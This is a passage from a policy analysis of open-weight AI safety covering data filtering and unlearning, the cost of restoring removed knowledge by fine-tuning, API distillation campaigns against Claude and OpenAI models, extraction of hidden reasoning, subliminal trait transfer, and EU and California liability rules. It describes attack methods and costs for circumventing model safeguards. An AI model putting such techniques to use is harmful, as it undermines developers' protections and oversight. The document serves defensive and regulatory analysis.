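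The trend was less favourable when someone fine-tuned the models. Larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning, as a proportion of their training compute, to catch up with their unfiltered equivalents. Unlearning weakened faster, though. At the largest size, an unlearned model caught up after one-thirteenth as many tokens of medical text as a token-filtered one.

In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further in *DETER*. They removed medical documents from the training data and, once every 50 training steps, adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting one of the removed documents. The table shows how many million tokens of medical research text a modifier needed before the model predicted such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

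| Model size (weights) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression (DETER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression during training worked much better than the alternatives, and its advantage grew with model size, although Glarou and Jaggi changed some settings for the largest model. It damaged the models' knowledge of biology somewhat, but much less than their knowledge of medicine. Even so, the modifier undid every method, and 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the largest model's training text.

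These numbers measure something different from the result in *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models withstood 305 million tokens of training, so the contrast is less alarming than it looks. Learning to predict medical text is easier than learning to answer expert questions, and in Glarou and Jaggi's own tests, models recovered the ability to answer medical questions more slowly than the ability to predict medical text. Glarou and Jaggi also gave the attacker the training settings that worked fastest. A claim that a model resists some number of tokens therefore means little unless the developer also states what the attacker was trying to recover and how hard the testers looked for a faster attack.

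### Filtering in models that people use

Rathi and Radford write that most frontier developers use basic data filtering for safety, and their examples include the open-weight families Gemma and Llama 3. OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, but this had no substantial effect on the model's biology scores. Meta filtered the data for Muse Spark and still couldn't rule out high risk.

Outsiders usually can't tell how strong these filters were. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what several developers had published and found that none said precisely what it had removed, how much, by what method, or how it had checked the result. A developer can say it filtered its data whether it deleted a few notorious websites or a whole field. EleutherAI documented its models much better, publishing the models, the training data and the filtering code, and withholding only the text it had removed. But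 these are research models that few people would choose for everyday work.

Without publishing the hazardous text, the developer could report the share of documents it removed in each field, the filter's error rates on a labelled sample, and the finished model's scores with its refusals switched off. Comparing these scores with those of an unfiltered model trained in the same way would show the filter's effect, though training a second large model just for this would be expensive. A pair of smaller models, one filtered and one unfiltered, would be a cheaper substitute.

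### The bounding claim as a cost

The bounding claim says that nobody with budget B can make a derivative more dangerous than T. Filtering and tamper-resistant training suggest putting it the other way round. Let K(W, T) be the cost of the cheapest change that takes the released weights W past the threshold:

K(W, T) = min { cost(W → W′) : c(W′) > T }

The claim is then K(W, T) > B, meaning that restoring this ability takes more than a stated amount of data and computing, B. The logic is unchanged, but readers can now compare B with the resources needed to get the same ability in other ways.

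Testing still gives the wrong kind of bound, since an attack that fails after $500 proves only that this particular attack wasn't enough.

The *Deep Ignorance* attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours, which would cost about $100 at $3 per chip-hour. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a figure of about $200. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 training steps isn't much in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more.

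Deep Ignorance argues that an attacker's main obstacle is getting good data. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and the paper suggests that collecting training material could take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how data quality affects the result. Also, once somebody shares the data, other attackers would no longer have to pay to collect it.

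A cost claim also goes out of date. The forum post uses estimates from Epoch AI that training gets about 1.4 times cheaper each year from cheaper computing alone, and about 4.2 times cheaper when better training methods are included. Suppose a developer wants to keep the ability out of reach of someone with $10,000 for three years. Today's cost would have to be about $27,000 (10,000 × 1.4³) if only hardware improves, or about $740,000 (10,000 × 4.2³) if methods improve too. The estimated cost for *Deep Ignorance* is less than a hundredth of even the lower figure.

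Larger models would close some of the gap, because each step of fine-tuning costs more. The post assumes that the cost grows as a power of the number of weights, C = C₀(N/N₀)^k. If the cost is $200 at 7 billion weights, it would reach $27,000 at 700 billion if k were about 1.07. The post reports finding no measurements of k, but Glarou and Jaggi's table allows a rough estimate, assuming that computing is proportional to tokens times weights. Between their smallest and largest models, k was about 0.9 for document filtering and 1.8 for suppression during training. On these figures, filtering alone would fall short of $27,000 and suppression might reach it, but this extrapolates from one billion weights to 700 billion, on a task much easier than the dangerous one.

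The protection from filtering is also limited, because nobody will pay more to repair a filtered model than it would cost to train an unfiltered one or download one from somebody else. Filtering therefore matters most when a developer releases a model that is clearly better than anything public, but such a model is also more useful to someone who supplies the missing facts in the prompt.

### One modifier who shares the result

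A burglar who opens one TL-15 safe still has to spend at least 15 minutes on the next. With open weights, one person can modify the model once, spending K, and upload the result for others to use, so B still has to be the budget of the richest party willing to publish a modified version.

That party needn't intend any harm. People publish models without refusals because many users find refusals annoying. Far fewer want a model that knows more virology, but those who do include vaccine researchers and drug companies, which have money, experts and excellent data. The biology start-up in METR's review of gpt-oss is an example. Filtering makes it more expensive for the start-up to add the missing knowledge, but also gives it a reason to do so, because its scientists need that knowledge. A dual-use filter removes useful knowledge by definition, so the better it works, the greater the demand for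 a version that puts the knowledge back.

A cost of $27,000, or even $740,000, wouldn't stop such a company. So on present evidence, a cost claim isn't enough to justify releasing a model whose full knowledge would be catastrophic in the wrong hands.

Deep Ignorance can support a more modest argument for a less dangerous model. A developer could claim that ordinary fine-tuning won't bring back the hazardous knowledge and that an amateur working alone would need hard-to-get data to restore it. The developer could then ask hosts such as Hugging Face to watch for derivatives trained on the filtered subject, and ask companies that restore the knowledge to keep those versions private. But hosts would depend on uploaders to describe their training data, and many don't.

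## Open models trained on the outputs of closed ones

Even if a developer keeps its weights private, anyone with an account on its service can collect the model's answers and distill them into a new model. If whoever trains the new model publishes its weights, the result is an open-weight model that learned some of its abilities from a closed one.

### How distillation through an API works

The distiller first gathers prompts, which it can write itself, generate with another model, or take from its own customers' conversations. It sends them to the teacher, saves the answers, throws out the bad ones, and fine-tunes a student on the rest. The student is usually a model the distiller has already trained, or an open-weight model such as Qwen. For prompts x₁ to xₙ and the teacher's answers y₁ to yₙ, fine-tuning looks for student weights θ that minimise

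L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's answer. The teacher's weights don't appear anywhere in this formula, so the distiller never needs them.

A company that distills its own model can also train the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain more information than the answer alone. Customers of a hosted model usually get only the text, but they can use the model to write practice tasks or to grade the student's attempts, and then use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

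Distillation is a normal technique, and Meta distilled its own model to make Muse Glimmer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside one company or under a permissive licence. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms of service.

### What a student learns

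Early experiments suggested that models trained on a closed model's outputs mostly learned its style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters found the models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's, but the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks the training data didn't cover well.

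Reasoning has transferred better. DeepSeek trained its smaller R1 models on about 800,000 examples, most of which included R1's full reasoning. A 32-billion-weight Qwen model trained this way solved 72.6% of the problems on a hard school maths competition, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek trained the same base model by reinforcement learning alone. *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) reports large gains in maths from training on only 1,000 examples of a Google model's reasoning.

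An open model can also gain dangerous skills from a closed model's harmless answers. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* tested this in chemistry by fine-tuning an open model on a safeguarded frontier model's answers to harmless questions from fields close to hazardous synthesis. This closed about 40% of the capability gap between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model. The gain was larger with more capable frontier models and more training data.

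A student can't learn anything that never affects the outputs it trains on. It also doesn't get the filters around a hosted teacher.

### Anthropic's accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Of more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and its answer, it attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 (under 1%) to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three.

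Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It wrote that the companies went through resellers who spread requests over large networks of accounts, and that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Each prompt looked ordinary on its own, but the prompts arrived in tens of thousands of variations aimed at one skill. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against a rubric.

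Anthropic could directly observe the traffic on its own service. It inferred who was behind the traffic from internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies, and said it was highly confident in the attribution. Outsiders can't check the attribution because Anthropic described this evidence without publishing the records. Anthropic could see less of what the companies did with the answers, although it reported that the timing of MiniMax's campaign matched the company's product plans.

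Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, accused seven Chinese companies and gave much larger numbers.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges (more than) | Alleged use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | Training Qwen on Claude's reasoning; help with AI research |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | Answering Kimi customers; extracting reasoning |
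| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | Answering some customers; extracting reasoning |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | Cleaning and grading training data |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | Replaying its own users' conversations |

Anthropic gave no counts for the other two. It alleged that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax used a shell company to run a reseller that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

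The totals measure traffic, and not all of it was necessarily used for training. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers its answers. Anthropic says Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. If so, the two companies used part of the traffic to serve customers, and sent those customers' private data to a company they hadn't chosen.

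### Accusations from OpenAI and the US government

OpenAI began raising the subject with American officials soon after DeepSeek released R1. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI, in a February 2026 memo to a House committee, accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories and described new methods of evading its defences. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes OpenAI's letter, which describes Chinese companies moving from copying reasoning to longer processes that combine generated data, data cleaning and reinforcement learning.

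In September OpenAI described a distillation campaign whose earliest known activity was in the first week of July. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the company said the operators had manipulated its models into reproducing reasoning that OpenAI hides from customers, without breaking its encryption or getting into a database. CyberScoop reported in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) that OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

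That month the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named six companies and called distillation the core of their AI development, "not merely a supplement". The agencies added that the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation.

Parts of this advisory are careless. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period they give. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published under a licence that lets anyone train on it.

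The agencies also wrote that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, and says Zhipu was the company that tried to distill Fable. Both accounts could be true, since the agencies may have had other information, but the claim about K3 needs better support.

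### Replies, and how much ability the companies gained

DeepSeek responded to part of the accusation in 2025, when Nature published its R1 paper. It told the journal's reviewers that R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, though its base model had trained on web pages that may contain AI-written text. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Z.AI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's later claims. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China's government rejected the accusations and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used them to hold back Chinese companies.

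Some people also find the complaint hypocritical, because authors and publishers accuse American developers of training on their work without permission. That is relevant to who deserves sympathy, but not to whether a distilled model is dangerous.

Anthropic wrote in February that the companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models. It published no measurement of this, and it used the claim to argue for controls on chip exports, a policy it already supported. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face told Nature in 2025 that he couldn't rule out that R1 had been trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that other groups' attempts to reproduce the method suggested DeepSeek hadn't needed them.

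The volume of data doesn't settle the question. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges are under a fifth of what it used to distill its own R1, so they seem unlikely to explain much of its success. But the 1,000-example experiment shows that a small amount of well-chosen reasoning can help a lot, and Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges are far more than any published experiment has needed. The best evidence would be a comparison of two models trained the same way, except that only one used the teacher's answers in training. The accused companies could run this comparison but have little reason to publish the result.

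### Where a closed model's safety case fails

The first section described a company whose chat model might help an amateur make a biological weapon. The company's safety case relied on refusal training, filters, staff who ban abusers, and private weights. Distillation affects each of the barriers around the model.

| Barrier | What the safety case assumes | Why distillation gets past it |
|---|---|---|
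| Private weights | Nobody can take the ability without taking the weights | The student learns from answers |
| Refusals and filters | Dangerous ability gets out only through dangerous answers | Harmless answers can teach skills with harmful uses |
| Monitoring | Abuse shows up in an account's behaviour | Resellers mix the traffic with other customers' requests, and some sell old conversations |
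| Bans | Closing the account ends the risk | The distiller keeps the data and the student |

A company's hosted service can be as safe as the company claims while an open model trained on its outputs is dangerous. As with open weights, a safety case that covers only the company's own service would omit this risk.

The missing claim resembles the bounding claim. Let W be the best open model that a distiller could start from, and let S(W, M, n) be the set of students that somebody could make from W, within budget B, using up to n answers from the closed model M. The extra danger due to M is:

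max { c(W′) : W′ ∈ S(W, M, n) } − max { c(W′) : W′ ∈ D(W, B) }

The second term is what a modifier could achieve with the same budget but without M's answers. If the difference is small, the distilled student adds little risk, even if it is dangerous. If the difference is large, a company has contributed to the danger of an open model even though it keeps its own weights private.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes a test in which student models learned from a teacher model's work on coding and defensive cybersecurity. One student saw the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other saw what customers normally see: final answers, summaries of the reasoning and tool use. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the student with the exact reasoning usually did better after fine-tuning, but that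 after further reinforcement learning it was ahead only when both students could use the most computing power OpenAI tried, and behind when they had less.

OpenAI reasonably concluded that hiding the reasoning can limit how much hacking ability passes to a student. But the advantage held only under some conditions, and the comparison measures only what the hidden reasoning adds. To bound the danger, a developer would also need to know how much the student trained on summaries gained over a student with no teacher.

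Both companies now treat distilled copies as a safety problem as well as a commercial one. OpenAI described its defences as closer to those it uses for biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic's September report covers distillation alongside biological misuse and hacking. But a safety framework, unlike a blog post or a threat report, commits a company to measure something and to act if it gets a given result. A framework that covered distilled copies could require a student test before each launch, in which the company would train the best available open model on its new model's outputs and compare the student's score with T. OpenAI did something similar when it fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm before publishing it.

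### Whether refusals pass to the student

Anthropic wrote in February that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" Claude's safeguards. By September it was stating without qualification that the safeguards do not transfer. It published no experiment supporting either statement. Filters and account bans by definition do not transfer, but refusals are part of a model's output, so a distilled model can in principle learn them.

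Experiments have found that training on another model's outputs can make a model more or less safe. Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitation models produced much less toxic text than the base models did, apparently because they had picked up ChatGPT's style. But Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, found that a safety-trained Llama model became less safe after being trained on R1's outputs. R1's own refusals were weak, and further training tends to weaken refusals in any case.

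The training data explains much of the difference. A student learns to refuse if its examples include refusals, but a distiller who wants coding skill has no reason to ask for bomb recipes, and may delete any refusals that turn up because they don't help teach coding. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) instead used R1 to write 15,000 examples of reasoning that ended in a refusal where appropriate, then trained R1's smaller students on them. It reports that the students became safer without losing reasoning ability. The distiller, not the teacher's developer, therefore decides whether the student refuses.

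CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that Anthropic found the safeguards of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 easy to get around, and that the US government's testing centre rated it the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far. Z.AI held back the model's weights for safety testing in August. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu distilled hacking skills from American models while developing it. Even if that is right, the weak safeguards show little about distillation, since many open models that nobody accuses of distillation also have weak safeguards.

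### Subliminal learning

A student model can also pick up traits that don't appear in its training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect and named it in *Subliminal Learning*. They told a teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the numbers alone. This student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

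They repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code. They also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave malicious answers to almost 10% of open-ended questions, while students of an ordinary teacher did so less than 1% of the time. Training on the teacher's written reasoning about maths problems had a similar effect.

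The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A simplified version of the researchers' mathematical argument shows why. Let θ₀ be the starting weights of both models, and suppose that training the teacher to have the trait moved its weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix that describes how small changes in the weights change the model's output on some input, which can be a list of numbers. The teacher's output then differs from the starting model's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step towards the teacher's output, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a positive step size. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's is

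Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the trait and usually moves towards it, whatever the input was. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the gap between its output and the teacher's mostly reflects other differences between the two models. An overlap therefore isn't guaranteed.

Whether the trait passes between models depends on their starting weights, not their product names. Cloud and colleagues found that it passed between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which, according to OpenAI, share an initialisation.

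This is mildly reassuring for a Chinese model distilled from Claude, since Claude's hidden traits, good or bad, shouldn't pass to it in this way. The risk is greater within families of open models. Suppose a hobbyist uses an uncensored Qwen variant to write maths exercises, and a company uses those exercises to fine-tune the ordinary Qwen model from the same base. The company could check every exercise, find nothing wrong, and still end up with a model that refuses less. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but Qwen's many derivatives create many opportunities for it.

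### Remedies and the objections to them

Developers have relied most on detection. OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by about 90 to 99%, but a company can count only the extraction it recognises. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the new defences.

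Detection also blocks some honest customers. Anthropic put its rate of wrongly blocked requests below 0.1%, which could still mean up to 10,000 in every 10 million legitimate requests. Since 24 September it has also charged for blocked requests in areas where such mistakes are rare. This makes probing more expensive, but customers blocked by mistake have to pay too. Classifiers also can't stop a company from buying conversations that ordinary customers have already had.

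Developers can also limit what their models return. Anthropic and OpenAI show customers summaries of a model's reasoning and keep the original encrypted or hidden. Distillers got round this by saving the encrypted reference to Claude's reasoning, opening a new session and getting Claude to turn it back into text. Anthropic has therefore stopped new accounts, and in some cases all accounts, from editing what comes before the reasoning in a conversation on its newer models, though it acknowledges that such edits have legitimate uses.

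OpenAI's automated attackers recovered hidden reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. That is a big improvement, but attackers need only a few methods that work. Anthropic described a laboratory that tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, and then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. If 0.2% of 12,000 tricks worked, the laboratory would still have 24 to use.

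Hiding the reasoning also has a safety drawback. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to follow what an automated agent is doing, since it often gives the first sign that the agent is going wrong. A summary helps somewhat, but customers have to trust that it includes the worrying parts.

The American agencies recommended that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, to make the data less valuable. A customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it, which could be dangerous if the customer were a hospital. The agencies also reported that distillers run quality checks to spot such countermeasures.

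They also recommended sharing information between developers, cloud companies and resellers, and OpenAI and Anthropic already share signs of distillation with other providers. The best argument for sharing is that one careful developer can push distillers towards a less careful one. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to distill hacking skills from Claude Fable, found that the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because their safeguards were weaker. But a mistaken accusation could lock a customer out of several services at once, and exchanging customer information between competitors raises questions about privacy and competition.

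All of these measures depend on the teacher model being a hosted service. Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Kimi K2.5 has public weights, so anyone can run it privately and see its full reasoning, and Moonshot has no account to ban. If Kimi K3 did learn from Claude, models trained on K3's answers could gain some of the same abilities.

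## Who is responsible for a modified model under AI laws

Someone who fine-tunes, merges or distils a model decides what the new version can do, but may lack both the money and the desire to test it. The original developer usually has the money to test the new version but never sees it. Lawmakers who want a safety argument for modified models have to decide which of the two must provide it.

The EU mostly leaves responsibility for a modified model with the original developer, and moves it to the modifier only after a very large modification. California nearly adopted a stricter version of that approach in 2024. US state laws passed since then mainly require developers to publish information about their own models, and don't clearly make anyone responsible for versions modified by others.

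### What the EU excuses open-source developers from

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model and places it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, sets out its interpretation of them in *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A developer that uploads its model to a site such as Hugging Face is still the provider, and the site doesn't take on the duties by hosting the files.

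Providers must document the model for the authorities, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the documentation duties and doesn't need a representative, as long as it doesn't charge for the model and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it. It must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the data summary, because published weights reveal little about the training data.

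Many open-weight models don't qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions. The European Commission rules out licences that forbid commercial use or require a separate agreement above a certain number of users, as Llama's does for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. A licence that forbids dangerous uses can still qualify if the restrictions are proportionate to the risk.

The Act's open-source exemption concerns documentation. The Act's main safety duties for general-purpose models apply only to those with "systemic risk", which are models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against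 theft. An open-source licence doesn't remove any of these duties, and for these models it doesn't exempt the provider from the documentation either.

A provider can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but not that its safeguards make the model harmless, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none. This rule makes sense for open weights, since modifiers can remove the safeguards.

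The rules for general-purpose models don't require anyone to show that a model below the systemic-risk threshold is safe, whether or not it has been modified. A company that builds such a model into a product may have separate duties for that product.

### The one-third rule

The AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. The Commission proposed that a modifier becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

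The threshold is relative to the original model's training compute because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. If the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly less than the 3.8 × 10²⁵ that Meta reported for the largest Llama 3.1, is presumed to pose systemic risk under the EU AI Act because it exceeds 10²⁵. Someone who modifies a model is generally treated as the provider of the modified version if they use more than a third of the original training compute, which is 10²⁵ operations for this model. A hobbyist who fine-tunes it with 10²¹ operations uses one ten-thousandth of that amount.

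If an Nvidia H100 chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the hobbyist spends about $1,400, while a modifier would have to spend about $14 million to become a provider.

| Duty | Original developer | Modifier using 10²¹ operations | Modifier using 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | Yes | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risk | Yes | No | Yes, for the new version |
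| Document the model | In full | No | Only the changes |
| Copyright policy and data summary | Yes | No | Only for the new data |

The Commission moves the safety duties to whoever makes a large enough change to a model because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a change will affect the risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes and account for them in its own assessment. It should therefore consider versions like a hobbyist's before release, but nobody has to test the hobbyist's particular version.

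The compute used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much more dangerous the change makes it. The attack that removed Llama 2's refusals cost under $200, and merging two models takes almost no compute. If one company fine-tunes a model using 20% of the original training compute, and a second company then does the same to the modified version, neither appears to pass the threshold, though together they used 40%.

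The Commission could treat a dangerous change as significant even if it took little compute, since the one-third figure is only indicative and the guidelines aren't binding; only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission's *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and presents the high threshold as a way to spare the vast majority of developers regulatory burden. The Commission acknowledges in the guidelines that few modifications currently meet the criterion, and calls it forward-looking.

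The rule works better for a rich, well-meaning modifier, such as the biology start-up in METR's review of gpt-oss. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours, so a third is 700,000, which would cost about $1.4 million at $2 an hour. A start-up with $50 million could easily exceed that and become the provider of its retrained model. But it would have to meet the safety duties only if its model counted as having systemic risk. Otherwise it would have to document its changes and provide a copyright policy and a summary for the new training data. Publishing the model under a qualifying open-source licence would exempt it from the documentation, but not from the copyright policy or the data summary.

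The test covers changes to an existing model, so it also applies when someone fine-tunes an open model on a closed model's answers. The compute used for fine-tuning is then measured against the compute used to train the open model. Neither the closed model's developer nor someone who fine-tunes the open model with little compute is the provider of the resulting model.

### What the Code of Practice requires for altered versions

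Providers can show that they meet their duties by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025). The code sets out what signatories with systemic-risk models commit to do.

Signatories can't limit their assessment to the version they release, because the Code defines a "model" to include versions with few or no safeguards, as well as widely used ones. They have to choose safeguards that are robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how they plan to distribute the model. Their testers have to draw out the model's full abilities, using methods such as fine-tuning, and be at least as good at this as the people likely to misuse the model. OpenAI tested gpt-oss in much the same way. Signatories also need a safety margin that allows for improvements after the assessment and for people getting around the safeguards.

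Together these commitments nearly require any signatory that publishes its weights to make a bounding claim. The modification budget is the weak point, because each signatory writes its own scenarios and so decides which attackers are likely. Samwald and colleagues define the outside attackers that a developer must consider when protecting its weights from theft as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, but they give no such figures for people who modify weights that are already public.

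For each model, a signatory to the Code must give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The report must also say what foreseeable conditions would make that explanation untrue, and the signatory must update it if they occur. For an open-weight model, one such condition might be somebody publishing a good dataset of laboratory mistakes. Updating the report wouldn't remove any copies of the model, though. The Code's remedies for an unacceptable risk include withdrawing or recalling a model, which is possible only before the weights spread. Its examples of safeguards include keeping the weights private at first, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3.

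The Code also requires outside evaluation before release, unless the signatory searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To meet that second exception, the new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant tests, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the reference must either predate the Code or have gone through a full assessment with acceptable results. This makes it harder to justify a series of releases that each score slightly higher than the last. In the earlier example of five developers, each release scored 3 points more than the one before, so each would probably need its own outside evaluation.

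Once the weights are public, the duty to protect them from theft ends. Signatories must still watch for harm, for instance by monitoring software repositories and public forums, and must make it easy for downstream modifiers to report serious incidents. Their first report is due two to 15 days after they learn that their model was involved, depending on the harm. An open-weight developer has no logs to check, so it may have to rely on news reports to learn of an incident.

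Google, OpenAI, IBM and Mistral, which have all published open-weight models, are listed as signatories on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot aren't listed. Meta refused to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. These four non-signatories have the same legal duties as the signatories if they offer systemic-risk models in the EU, but they have to show compliance in some other way.

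The Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1 and Llama 3.1. The later deadline does not apply to gpt-oss, which OpenAI released on 5 August 2025.

The guidelines don't cover other EU laws, such as the Cyber Resilience Act and product liability rules, which treat open-source software in their own ways.

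### SB 1047: the original developer answers for derivatives

SB 1047, a bill California's legislature passed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, and it explicitly named their derivatives. The archived text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) defines a "covered model derivative" to include an unmodified copy, a copy changed by means other than fine-tuning, a copy combined with other software, and some fine-tuned copies.

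The bill would have required the developer to write a safety protocol before training began, with a procedure for testing both the model and its derivatives. The protocol would have had to describe in detail how the tests assessed later modifications, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk that either would cause one. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked its compliance every year.

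Of the laws and bills compared here, SB 1047 came closest to requiring a bounding claim, and unlike the EU's Code, it set a budget. A modifier who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of the result and taken on the duties. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, summarised this as making fine-tuners responsible from $10 million and original developers responsible below that. But the bill required a fine-tune to meet both the compute and cost thresholds. At the prices used above, 3 × 10²⁵ operations would cost about $42 million, so the original developer would have remained responsible for many fine-tunes costing well over $10 million.

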